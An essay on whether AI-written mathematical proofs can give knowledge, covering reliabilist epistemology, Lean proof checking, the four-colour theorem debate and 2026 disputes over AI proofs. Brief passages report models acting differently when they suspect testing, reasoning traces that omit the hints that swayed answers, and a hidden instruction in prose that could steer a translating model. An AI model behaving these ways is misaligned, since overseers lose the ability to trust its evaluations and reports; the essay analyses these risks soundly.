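Humphreys also argued that counting errors isn't enough, because a rare mistake can be so serious that people should stop relying on the system. Durán (2025), in *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms*, considers this a compelling challenge to his own view. He discusses the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed about 37 seconds after launch. Its guidance software tried to store the rocket's horizontal velocity as a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. Engineers had reused the software from the Ariane 4, where it had worked, but the Ariane 5 flew differently and produced a larger number.

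Durán blames such errors on evidence of reliability that was missing, inadequate or incorrect, and describes conditions under which people should suspend or revise their view of a system. For the Ariane 5, he says formal verification of the software would have caught the problem. Additional successful Ariane 4 flights wouldn't have revealed it, because that rocket's flights never produced a number that was too large.

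Engineers could have found the fault by reading the code and working out which velocities it could handle. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, argues that scientists can't do this with deep learning models, which include language models. He distinguishes these models from two kinds of instrument that scientists trust for reasons besides past success.

The first kind works by a physical process. In a Geiger counter, radiation frees an electron in a gas, and that electron frees others until there is a measurable charge. This happens every time the conditions are right. The second kind follows a procedure based on theory, as a computer simulation does when it approximates an equation's solution. People may be unable to check each calculation, but mathematicians know why the procedure works and when it fails.

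Duede thinks deep learning fits neither kind. Training adjusts a mathematical function until it gives the right outputs for the examples, but nobody can state the general rules it then follows. Many functions can do equally well on the same test but behave differently on new inputs. In some fields, unusual cases are also common enough that even a large test will miss many of them. Duede calls relying on past success alone "brute induction" and concludes that it can't justify believing the model is reliable.

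Astronomers in Galileo's time didn't understand how their lenses magnified, so they may seem to be a counterexample. Duede replies that they could still have good reason to think some constant physical process connected the telescope to the world. They could find out by experiment where it worked well and then rely on it within those limits. People can also test a trained model, but they lack a similar reason to expect it to work beyond the conditions they tested.

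Duede's conclusion is too strong if it covers random samples. A specialist who draws 300 outputs at random and finds them all correct has good evidence about the rest of that batch, even if she doesn't know how the model works. His argument is much more convincing when the new outputs differ from the ones people tested, as unreadable proofs do.

Duede also considers whether scientists can trust a model as they trust an expert. Like Hardwig, he thinks that relying on an expert is acceptable only if someone has good reasons for the claim, and he argues that opacity prevents people from evaluating a model's reasons. He was writing mainly about systems that predict and classify. A model that writes a proof does give reasons, but they are little help if nobody can follow them. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, says philosophers have generally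 accepted opaque instruments in science only if some trustworthy person understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it. She finds that AI-based science can lack such a person.

Duede still thinks scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning. He expects the justification to come from new methods of studying these models, which he considers promising but not yet robust.

### How a record can mislead

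A model's record on questions people can check is only as reliable as the answer key. FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, was written and reviewed by specialists. Epoch AI published a corrected version in June 2026, which addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, according to its page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Mistakes in answer keys are probably most common on questions this hard, because few people can check them. A model's record is therefore likely to be least dependable on the questions closest to those that nobody can check.

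A bad answer key can make a model look worse or better than it is. OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed from SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability. According to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and press coverage, at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the full set. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data. A model that had memorised the expected solutions could pass a flawed test that a better programmer would fail, so a very high score could partly reflect memory.

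Selective publication is harder for outsiders to detect. Suppose a company asks a model for proofs of 1,000 open problems, has specialists check the results, and publishes only the 50 that pass. Readers will see only correct proofs, although the model was right 5% of the time, so the published record overstates how likely the next, unchecked proof is to be right. Developers could avoid this by announcing the problems in advance and reporting every attempt. Duede similarly argues that nobody can calculate the track record of deep learning as a whole, because the many failed attempts to train a good model never become public.

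A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. In 2015 American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed some diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and to run their pollution controls fully only during one. A language model could come to do something similar without being programmed to, because training could teach it that certain kinds of question are marked carefully. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Those tests examined the model's behaviour rather than its accuracy, so they don't show that it is less accurate on ordinary questions. Testers can reduce the problem by sampling from real use, where nothing marks out the questions they will later check. But they can't hide the difference between questions that have known answers and questions that obviously don't.

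### Evidence that arrives later

Some answers can't be checked now but can be later. Since 1994, the organisers of a contest called CASP have asked teams to predict the shapes of proteins before laboratories publish them, and have then compared the predictions with the laboratories' results. Google DeepMind's system AlphaFold did very well in 2020, and Durán notes that it can be accurate to the level of atoms even for proteins with no known relatives of similar shape. The contest tests the second step because entrants can't look up the answers. The test is imperfect, since laboratories can determine some proteins' shapes more easily than others, and a system might do worse on the harder ones.

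People could run a similar test on proofs. They could record which of a model's claims nobody can check today, wait until better methods make some of them checkable, and see how many were right. If the model did as well on these as on questions people could already check, this would be some evidence that it is also reliable when people can't check its answers. But mathematicians will probably manage to check the easiest claims first, so the evidence would be weakest for the claims that still can't be checked.

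Successful predictions can also support a claim when nobody can follow the reasoning behind it. BenevolentAI used a system that searched biomedical data to identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. Clinical trials later found that the drug reduced deaths among hospital patients. Doctors who prescribe it can rely on those trials and don't need to know whether the system usually picks good drugs. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) argues that opacity matters when scientists treat a model's output as a finding, but much less when they use it, as in this case, to decide what to investigate.

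Correct predictions are a less secure guide to whether a theory is true. Durán points out that Ptolemy's model of the heavens predicted the positions of planets accurately although it was wrong about how they move. In mathematics, even a very long run of correct predictions can mislead. The Mertens conjecture concerns how many whole numbers up to a given limit are products of an even number of different primes, and how many are products of an odd number. The conjecture is that the difference between the two counts is always less than the square root of the limit, for any limit above 1. Nobody has found a limit for which this fails, but Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved in 1985 that some exist. So a model could present a false claim as a theorem, and people could confirm it in every case they tried.

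### Evidence from inside the model

A model's inner workings might directly support the second step by showing that the model reaches hard answers in the same way as easy ones. They contain useful information, such as the internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured, but people would have to assume that this confidence means the same thing on questions without an answer key.

Duede is cautious about methods for looking inside models. He says most of those available when he wrote were local: they estimate how small changes to one input would affect the output. They can't reveal the general rules a model follows or where those rules will fail. Researchers also haven't established when some of these methods should be used. A researcher who relied on one would have to show that it was reliable on the hard cases, and so would face the same problem she was trying to solve.

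Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it for signs of guessing or gaps. But the written steps may leave out what determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek's R1 did so in 39%. Both models are now old, and later ones may mention such hints more often. An obvious mistake in the written reasoning can still be a useful reason to doubt an answer, but reasoning that looks sound is a weaker reason to trust one, especially if it is too long for anyone to read.

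How a model reached its answer matters less for proofs than for other answers. A valid proof establishes its theorem even if the model copied it or guessed each line. But people can't tell whether a proof is valid if they can't read it, and seeing part of how the model found it usually won't tell them.

### Where the record carries over

A good record on checked answers best supports the unchecked ones when people could check any answer but don't have time to check them all. A company with 100,000 translated invoices can check a random sample of 3,000 and, if it finds no errors, rely on the rest without understanding the system. It must check a new sample when it changes the model or receives a different kind of invoice.

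The inference is also reasonable for predictions about the physical world that later experiments can test, if the new cases resemble those already predicted correctly. A good record in one setting may still not hold in another. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system for recommending cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but Durán reports that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched or nearly matched local doctors' best diagnoses. The local doctors weren't necessarily right, but hospitals there couldn't simply rely on the American record.

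A model's record on checked proofs best supports a new, unchecked proof when that proof is of ordinary length, uses familiar methods and is unread only because the specialists are busy. The support weakens as the proof gets longer or moves into a field where the model has few scored results. There is no exact point at which the support becomes too weak for knowledge, partly because people disagree about how reliable a source must be to give someone knowledge.

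The 1,147-page Yang–Mills proof is well beyond that point if the record is the only evidence. Nobody has scored a collection of similar proofs, and an error rate that is small on short proofs could make failure likely on one this long. A strong record would still give mathematicians a reason to take the claim more seriously than a stranger's and to look for a way to check it.

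## Can a proof that nobody can read give knowledge?

A good track record can't settle whether a very long proof is correct, but another machine could check the proof. Philosophers have debated whether people can know a theorem this way since the 1970s, when two mathematicians used a computer to finish a proof that nobody could check by hand.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie asked how many colours a map needs if neighbouring countries must have different colours, as Scientific American's *How a Doodler’s Problem Sparked a Controversy in Math* recounts. Four always seemed to be enough. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a mistake. Wilson notes in a history of the problem that Kempe's failed proof contained ideas that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used in their 1976 solution.

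If some map needs five colours, there must be a smallest map that does. Appel and Haken drew up a list of 1,834 configurations, or arrangements of countries, which they later cut to 1,482. They showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one configuration on the list. They also showed that it couldn't contain any of them, because one could replace the configuration with something smaller, colour the new map with four colours, and turn that colouring into one for the original map. So no map needs five colours. Appel and Haken did the first part largely by hand and used a computer for the second. The philosophers Duede and Davey (2024) say in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that the computer ran for over a month.

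Appel and Haken later wrote that mathematicians who hadn't followed the earlier work were "rather dismayed" by the result. Others took it on trust. The blog post *the four color theorem* (2009) is open about this. Its author tends to believe the proof is correct, though not from first-hand knowledge, and mentions knowing Appel's son, who helped with the programming. The author also admires Haken for giving four-fifths of the credit to earlier mathematicians, and adds, "Someone like that deserves to be right." These are the kind of reasons Fricker recommends for trusting people, but they are little help in deciding whether the computer made a mistake.

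The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting the four-colour theorem meant changing what counts as a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a rational person can grasp and verify it as a whole (Tanswell and Berg, 2025, *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*). Nobody could do this for the theorem's proof. Tymoczko thought that anyone who believed the theorem was relying on the extra premise that carefully written programs reliably give true results.

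People can learn whether that premise is true only from experience. Philosophers call knowledge a priori if its justification doesn't depend on experience, as with 5 + 7 = 12, and empirical if it does. Tymoczko concluded that people know the four-colour theorem only empirically, much as they know the result of an experiment. He also imagined a supercomputer that reported a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic, with a proof too complex for anyone to follow except in outline. Most people would presumably suspect that the computer had made an error before they gave up arithmetic.

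Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker replied in 1980 that long human calculations depend on experience too, because mathematicians assume that whoever did them made no mistakes. If so, the computer introduced nothing new in principle.

### Burge on computers and memory

Tyler Burge gives a different answer in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). He had earlier compared testimony to memory, and here he extends the comparison to computers. A mathematician who uses a result she remembers proving is not doing an experiment on her brain. Burge calls memory a rational resource, meaning something people may rely on in reasoning unless they have grounds for doubt. A thermometer is not a rational resource, because reading it goes beyond reasoning.

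Burge thinks Appel and Haken's computer was also a rational resource, since it did their reasoning for them. On his view, they were therefore entitled to accept its print-outs without first gathering evidence that computers are reliable. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains a related comparison with diagrams. A geometer may need to look at a diagram to follow a proof, but on the traditional view her justification comes from understanding the proof, and her eyesight only makes that understanding possible.

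An a priori justification in Burge's sense can be mistaken, and experience can defeat it. If an engineer had told Appel and Haken that their computer was faulty, they would have lost their entitlement. Burge also considers a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. If she is nearly always right, people have inductive grounds for believing her, but not the a priori justification that Appel and Haken had.

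Graham reports that by 2011 Burge had given up part of his view of testimony. Burge had held that if Sally knows a priori that 65,537 is prime and tells Rick, Rick can come to know it a priori too. He now thinks that the justification people get from testimony is always empirical. The justification for believing a print-out would seem to be empirical too, unless one treats the print-out as the end of the mathematicians' own reasoning and not as testimony. But Burge and Tymoczko agree that people know the four-colour theorem, and differ only over what kind of knowledge it is.

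### Opaque models and transparent checkers

Duede and Davey (Philosophy of Science, 2025) accept Burge's argument for Appel and Haken's program and ask whether it extends to AI. Appel and Haken understood the program's method and could have carried it out themselves with enough time. At any moment they could in principle have said which configuration the program was checking and how. Duede and Davey call such a program mathematically transparent, meaning that people understand the procedure it follows and can see how the code carries it out, even if they don't follow the whole run.

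A trained neural network fails this test. Suppose a mathematician trains one to recognise graphs that need no more than four colours. A graph here is a network of points and lines that can represent a map. The network makes no mistakes on the test examples, so she gives it Appel and Haken's 1,834 graphs, and it classifies them all as four-colourable. (Duede and Davey simplify here, because Appel and Haken needed more than this from each graph, but that doesn't affect the argument.) She now has strong inductive grounds for believing the theorem, but she doesn't know it a priori, because she can't say what procedure the network followed.

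If the network identified a graph as needing five colours, she could check that graph by hand. If the result was correct, she would know from her own check, not from the network, that the four-colour theorem was false. Something similar happened in 2023 with the problem of how many points one can choose from a grid with three positions in each direction without choosing three in a line. In eight dimensions, the largest known set had 496 points until programs written by a language model produced one with 512. Nobody could follow how the model arrived at those programs, but mathematicians could verify the set.

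For proofs too long for people to verify, Duede and Davey suggest having the model write out its proof in a formal language, then running a transparent proof checker on it. The checker would play the same role for its users as Appel and Haken's program did for Appel and Haken. If it finds no errors, its users know a priori that a correct proof exists, and so that the theorem is true, even though they can't follow the model or read the proof. If a model only announces a theorem, there is no proof to check, and people have at most inductive grounds for believing it.

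### How a proof checker works

In Lean, the language that Alpöge used for the Riemann Hypothesis, a proof is an object that a program can inspect. Here is a very small theorem:

```lean
theorem chain (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) (p : P) : R :=
  h2 (h1 p)
```

P, Q and R are statements, h1 is a proof that P implies Q, h2 is a proof that Q implies R, and p is a proof of P. The theorem is that R follows. In the last line, which is the theorem's proof, applying h1 to p gives a proof of Q, and applying h2 to that gives a proof of R. Lean would reject `h1 (h2 p)` because h2 must be applied to a proof of Q, and p is a proof of P.

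A part of Lean called the kernel makes these comparisons. It has several thousand lines of code. The rest of the system is much larger and includes programs that search for proofs or fill in routine steps. A bug in one of those programs, or a wrong guess by a language model, can't by itself get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel checks whatever they produce.

Mathematicians were using such systems, which they call proof assistants, well before language models could write proofs. Riehl's *A new paradigm for mathematical proof?* describes how Thomas Hales launched a project to formalise his proof of the Kepler conjecture after its referees could say only that they were 99% certain of it. The project took eleven years and led to a paper with 22 authors. Georges Gonthier also formalised the four-colour theorem, so a checker has now tested both the parts that Appel and Haken's successors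 did by hand and the parts they left to a computer.

People who rely on a checker still have to trust that its kernel follows the rules and that the computer runs the kernel correctly. Tanswell and Berg recall that some early Pentium processors made errors in division, which the mathematician Thomas Nicely discovered when his calculations with primes went wrong. Anyone worried about this can repeat the check on another machine or use a second checker written by different people. The axioms, or basic assumptions, must also be consistent, since anything follows from a contradiction, and a proof mustn't add assumptions of its own. Lean can list the axioms a theorem depends on, and it flags any unfinished step.

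A checker can't determine whether the theorem is the one people wanted. The twin prime conjecture is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes two apart, such as 11 and 13. In other words, for every number n there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. Compare two attempts to write this in Lean:

```lean
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n ∧ Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
∀ n : ℕ, ∃ p, p > n → Nat.Prime p ∧ Nat.Prime (p + 2)
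```

The upper line is correct. In the lower line, an arrow meaning "if … then" replaces the first "and", so the line means that for every n there is a number p such that, *if* p is larger than n, then p and p + 2 are prime. This is trivially true because p can be 0, which is never larger than n, so neither p nor p + 2 has to be prime. Lean would correctly accept a one-line proof of it, and a careless reader might conclude that a machine had verified the twin prime conjecture.

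To catch this mistake, someone has to know both the mathematics and the formal language, but she only has to read the statement and the definitions it uses, which may be far shorter than the proof. Alpöge's proof has about 17 million lines, whereas a few lines are enough to state the Riemann Hypothesis using definitions from Lean's standard mathematical library. The Yang–Mills result would be harder to check, because experts would first have to agree on exactly what it means for the theory to exist, and any of the definitions they wrote could contain a mistake.

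Riehl proposes that mathematicians shouldn't count an AI-generated text as a proof until a proof assistant has accepted a formal version and expert referees have vetted both that version and the accompanying prose. If vetting means reading everything, this rule would exclude Alpöge's proof. Referees could meet a weaker rule that required them to vet only the statement, the definitions and the axioms.

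### Why Tanswell and Berg are not convinced

Tanswell and Berg accept that a person can be very well justified in believing a theorem, for instance because an expert told her it is true, without having what they call mathematical justification. They illustrate the difference with the Miller–Rabin test for prime numbers. A number that isn't prime passes one round of the test with probability at most 1/4, so it passes 50 independent rounds with probability at most (1/4)⁵⁰, less than one in 10³⁰. Long human proofs are much more likely to contain errors, yet mathematicians don't count a passed test as a proof. Therefore, reliability alone can't be what makes a justification mathematical.

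Their first argument against AI proofs adapts a puzzle that Saul Kripke drew from Wittgenstein. "Quus" is an operation that gives the same results as "plus" until the total exceeds some number that nobody has ever reached. Every sum anyone has done fits quus as well as plus. A model learns from a finite number of examples, so we can't tell from its record whether it has learned addition or something like quus. For example, it might get 2 + 2 right everywhere except on line 1,389 of a proof.

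People also learn from a finite number of examples, but Tanswell and Berg reply that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience shows they seldom diverge in this way. Models already behave oddly. For example, early models could prove that the square root of 2 is irrational but often failed with the square root of 3.

The argument gives a reason not to treat a model's record as a substitute for a proof, and Duede and Davey would agree. It doesn't show that a strange departure is likely. Tanswell and Berg say their case would hold however reliable models became, but they also use models' past behaviour as evidence that the danger is real. Better behaviour would weaken that evidence, even if models remained very unlike people.

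The puzzle also matters much less once there is a formal proof. If a model treats 2 + 2 as 5 on line 1,389, the kernel will reject that line regardless of which concept the model had, because the kernel applies the same definition of addition throughout.

Their second argument is that people are bad at checking a machine's proofs. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's term "reverse centaur" for an arrangement in which the machine does the creative work and a person looks for its mistakes. Mathematicians who referee a colleague's paper often consider the overall idea and whether the methods suit the problem. They assume that the author is writing in good faith and wouldn't go wrong in routine passages. A model's errors can occur anywhere in a proof that looks convincing, so readers have to be equally careful with every line. Staying that careful gets harder as errors become rarer, as Naito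 also argues.

Riehl's examples give this argument mixed support. When one of her students asked Google's Gemini about orthogonal matrices, which represent rotations and reflections, it defined them correctly but then claimed that the all-zero matrix was one. A person who understood the definition would be unlikely to say that. But another AI-written argument she describes contained a subtle, optimistic mistake of a kind mathematicians often make. Human proofs can be hard to check too. Riehl quotes Vladimir Voevodsky, who found errors in his own published work, as saying that mathematicians hardly ever check a trusted author's technical argument in detail if it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

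Even if AI proofs are harder to check than human proofs, checking them gives the same kind of justification. A specialist who works through a three-page proof and understands every step knows the theorem, whoever or whatever wrote the proof. The difficulty of checking matters more for long proofs in prose, where she may not manage to check every step.

Tanswell and Berg also doubt that machine checking can help. They imagine a language model translating a prose proof into a formal one, which Lean then checks. If Lean rejects the formal proof, the error may be in the translation. If Lean accepts it, the translation may have changed the theorem, added an assumption or made the argument circular. Someone could also hide an instruction in the prose telling the model to output a proof of something easier. People would therefore have to check the translation, which would make them reverse centaurs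 again.

Tanswell and Berg are right that a rejection is weak evidence against the prose proof. An acceptance is much better evidence for the theorem, provided that someone has read the formal statement. If the statement is right and the proof adds no assumptions, the theorem holds even if the formal proof has nothing to do with the prose, though whoever wrote the prose may not learn whether their own argument worked. A hidden instruction could mislead the translating model, but it can't affect the kernel, which only applies its rules. Tanswell and Berg suggest that a translation could subtly trivialise the theorem and the proof together, as in the twin prime example. That is a serious danger if nobody reads the statement, or if it depends on hundreds of new definitions that the model wrote. Reading those definitions could be as tedious and error-prone as the checking they warn about.

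They add that an accepted proof gives only probabilistic justification. But a proof checker can accept a false theorem only if something has gone wrong with the code, the hardware or the axioms, whereas the Miller–Rabin primality test can pass a number that isn't prime even when everything works correctly. In this respect, a checker is more like a careful reader than like a primality test.

Tanswell and Berg also don't settle what mathematical justification is. They note that mathematicians can accept a proof that isn't surveyable. For example, the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry, has a proof that many people wrote and that runs to thousands of pages. Those involved expect it to contain errors but think experts could easily fix them. Without a clearer standard of justification, it is hard to assess the claim that a machine-checked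 proof must always fall short of it.

Duede and Davey's argument also has a weakness, because a checker is transparent only to people who understand it. Most mathematicians haven't studied Lean's kernel, and few of those who believe Alpöge's result will have run his code. They take programmers' word that the kernel works and the Lean organisation's word that it accepted the proof. If Duede and Davey are right, a few experts may know the Riemann Hypothesis a priori while everyone else knows it through testimony. But that testimony comes from people and is about a program small enough for outsiders to inspect. This is a good reason to reject premise 2 for formal proofs, since people can assess the checker even if they can't read the proof or assess the model.

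### Knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why

Someone can learn from a textbook that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A picture can also show her why. Start with one dot and put an L-shaped border of three dots around it to make a two-by-two square. A border of five makes a three-by-three square, and so on. Once she sees this, she can answer questions that the textbook didn't mention, such as what happens if she leaves out the 1. (The total is one less than a square.)

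Many computer proofs don't explain why their results are true. A standard Sudoku puzzle needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. Mathematicians proved this by having a computer search through the 16-clue possibilities and find none with a unique solution. People know that the answer is 17, but the search doesn't explain why it isn't 16 or 18. Tanswell and Berg point out that many human proofs don't explain their results either, so the difference between human and computer proofs is one of degree.

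Riehl calls human understanding the real point of mathematics. She finds that formalising a proof herself makes her think more clearly, because the proof assistant rejects anything vague. If a model formalises the proof, she gets the same assurance that the theorem is true but misses the practice in thinking clearly. Kevin Buzzard is leading a project to formalise a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, partly because he wondered whether any one person completely understands a proof of it.

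A formal proof can still help people understand a theorem. A mathematician can delete one of the theorem's assumptions, run the checker again and see which steps fail. From this she may learn what the assumption was for. With a proof as long as Alpöge's, though, she might find thousands of failed steps and still not see the idea that connects them.

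## What happened in 2026 when AI proofs outran the mathematicians who could check them?

For decades philosophers debated computer proofs using a few famous cases. In 2026, AI systems produced more claimed theorems within months than specialists could read. Some people could run the code and others could judge whether a formal statement was the right one, but hardly anyone could follow the arguments.

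### The smell test and the Leiden Declaration

Referees judge a paper partly by whether its overall approach seems right, a first impression that Klowden and Tao (2026) call the proof's "smell" in *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI*. When the strategy is clear, a local error such as a wrong sign is more likely to be fixable. AI systems make this impression less reliable because their proofs can look flawless and still claim, for instance, that all odd numbers are prime.

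In March, Klowden and Tao wrote that deep conjectures were still out of reach for an AI system working alone, but by the autumn this was no longer true.

By June, journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could vet, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*. That month, 16 researchers from 15 universities published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union supports. The declaration identifies five threats, according to Leiden University's *Leiden Declaration*. The first is proofs that look convincing but contain almost invisible errors, and the others include uncredited borrowing and hype. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose their AI tools and prompts, and to treat AI as a tool, with a human fully responsible for its results. Sparrow and Flenady's worry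 about vouching for outputs that people can't verify applies here.

Some of the year's results were easier to assess. The Week's *The controversy over OpenAI's maths miracle* mentions that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that had stood for nearly a century. A mathematician can check such a counterexample by calculation, however the model found it, but the proofs that followed in September could not be checked this way.

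### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work* explains that Jean Leray proved in 1934 that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. Nobody knew whether the equations could later break down and give an infinite speed. This question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million.

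On 8 September OpenAI announced that about 10,000 AI agents had found such a breakdown in 88 hours. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that the company made the announcement on a call with reporters, before outsiders had seen the proof. People outside the company had only its word until it published a 166-page paper with a Lean formalisation.

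Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) found few mathematicians who doubted the result. The Lean code had compiled, meaning Lean had accepted the formal proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said the community seemed to agree that the proof was correct, but that the paper "is not written for humans". James Maynard of Oxford had found it very difficult to get any understanding from it.

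Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it "a terribly written paper", though he admitted that his own weren't very well written either. He and Alpöge, who works at Anthropic but worked on the problem in his spare time, had used AI to solve three closely related problems. Understanding AI's *OpenAI spent millions to solve this famous math problem* reports that Buckmaster released about 245 pages of drafts the night before OpenAI's announcement. He accused the company of taking up the problem after hearing of their work, and told NPR that OpenAI had known far more about that work than it admitted. OpenAI says that rumours prompted its effort, but denies using the pair's prompts or proofs. Sébastien Bubeck, who led the effort, called Buckmaster's allegations "false and inflammatory".

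Although the theorem is true either way, the dispute over credit matters to anyone who wants to use this success as evidence about the model's next proof. A model that solved the problem unaided has shown more ability than one that started from other people's unpublished ideas, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened.

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a letter called "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics". They warned that the industry's rush to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematics, the Hindustan Times reports. Maynard, who signed it, told NPR that the aim had been human understanding, not just an answer. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that more than 8,000 mathematicians signed a joint statement complaining that OpenAI had left no time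 for proper writing or for citing earlier work.

OpenAI responded by helping to set up an independent Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence. On 29 September the group urged AI companies to publish results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them. It also asked them to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models. OpenAI declined, saying that such tests help it develop tools for science.

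### A proof and its supposed translation

Mathematicians trusted the Navier–Stokes result because of the Lean code. On 6 October, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the code did not match the original paper.

They begin with a simple theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof, which factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that neither factor is negative in that range. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked ChatGPT to write the argument in Lean, it produced a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. The theorem is therefore true, but the original argument is still wrong.

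A system that succeeds whenever Lean accepts its proof does not need to preserve the written argument. It can repair a bad step or find a different route, and it must do one or the other if the written argument is wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues describe two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. One concerns Lemma 8.6, which limits how large the solution of a certain equation, and its derivatives, can be. In simplified notation, the two versions are:

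- Paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C‖F‖ₘ₊₄
- Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K‖F‖ₘ₊₅

Here F is a given function, N⁻¹F is the solution, and ‖F‖ₘ measures the size of F and its derivatives up to order m. C and K are constants that may depend on m. The Lean estimate is weaker because it needs control over one more derivative of F. The other mismatch concerns the effect of pressure, for which the Lean code proves a different inequality by a different method.

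The Lean proof reaches the final theorem without the paper's versions of these steps, so the theorem doesn't depend on them. But a mathematician who wanted to use Lemma 8.6 in her own work couldn't rely on the code to confirm it. She could easily have assumed that it did, because OpenAI's repository had described the code as formalising the results in the paper.

Bastounis and colleagues say the code establishes the theorem, while the paper needs the same scrutiny as any other. They don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen similarly told the Hindustan Times that the code accurately reflects a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two distinct proofs. According to Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Formel und Code stimmen nicht überein*, OpenAI has also confirmed the mismatch, which the team noticed only after two weeks of detailed checking. When asked directly about Lemma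 8.6, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described the discrepancy in under four minutes. A model can evidently help with this sort of check when someone tells it where to look.

The paper also argues that resolving ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will ever stop), which no program can solve in every case. This result rules out a translator that always works, but a person or program may still translate a particular paper faithfully. The Navier–Stokes mismatches don't seem to involve ambiguity, since the paper and the code clearly state different inequalities.

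### The October manuscripts

OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts on the same day. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and sorted the published results into 372 families. If each family answers one problem, the release covers about 9% of those attempted, though the model may have solved others that OpenAI thought too minor to publish. OpenAI said nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that OpenAI didn't publish the prompts, and that Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician, advised treating the single-prompt claim as unverified until others could use the model and repeat the results.

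About 42% of the main results in OpenAI's manuscripts have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An outsider could run the code and read the formal statement for these results, but had to work through the paper or trust the model for the rest. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that unformalised results could contain errors.

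The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in two others. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. These 17 manuscripts are about 2.4% of the release, but we can't infer the overall error rate from such early corrections.

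Alex Townsend of Cornell University wasn't surprised that one error had spread to several manuscripts, and thought OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified ones first. Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Infobae reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. That is far below the 42% for the whole release, perhaps because number theory is harder to formalise or because OpenAI has added formalisations since. The overall figure may mislead a reader who cares about only one part of the release.

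Sutherland expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but thinks some will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Evidently, whether an expert reads a paper can still depend on its source. Michael Douglas of Harvard was enthusiastic and said the release began "a new era" for mathematics and mathematical physics.

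News reports disagreed about whether the advisory group had confirmed the results. Engadget wrote that it had, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* said the group had not endorsed them. In Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, OpenAI said it had consulted the group about how to release the work. Someone who read only Engadget could easily have believed that independent experts had checked hundreds of proofs, when the experts had probably only advised on publishing them.

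### Yang–Mills

OpenAI handled its Yang–Mills result differently. According to the announcement of 26 October, quoted in Woit's *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), its models wrote the proof on 9 September and OpenAI finished the Lean formalisation on 16 October. OpenAI published neither, but gave both to the five physicists, led by David Gross. The advisory group called for the immediate release of both.

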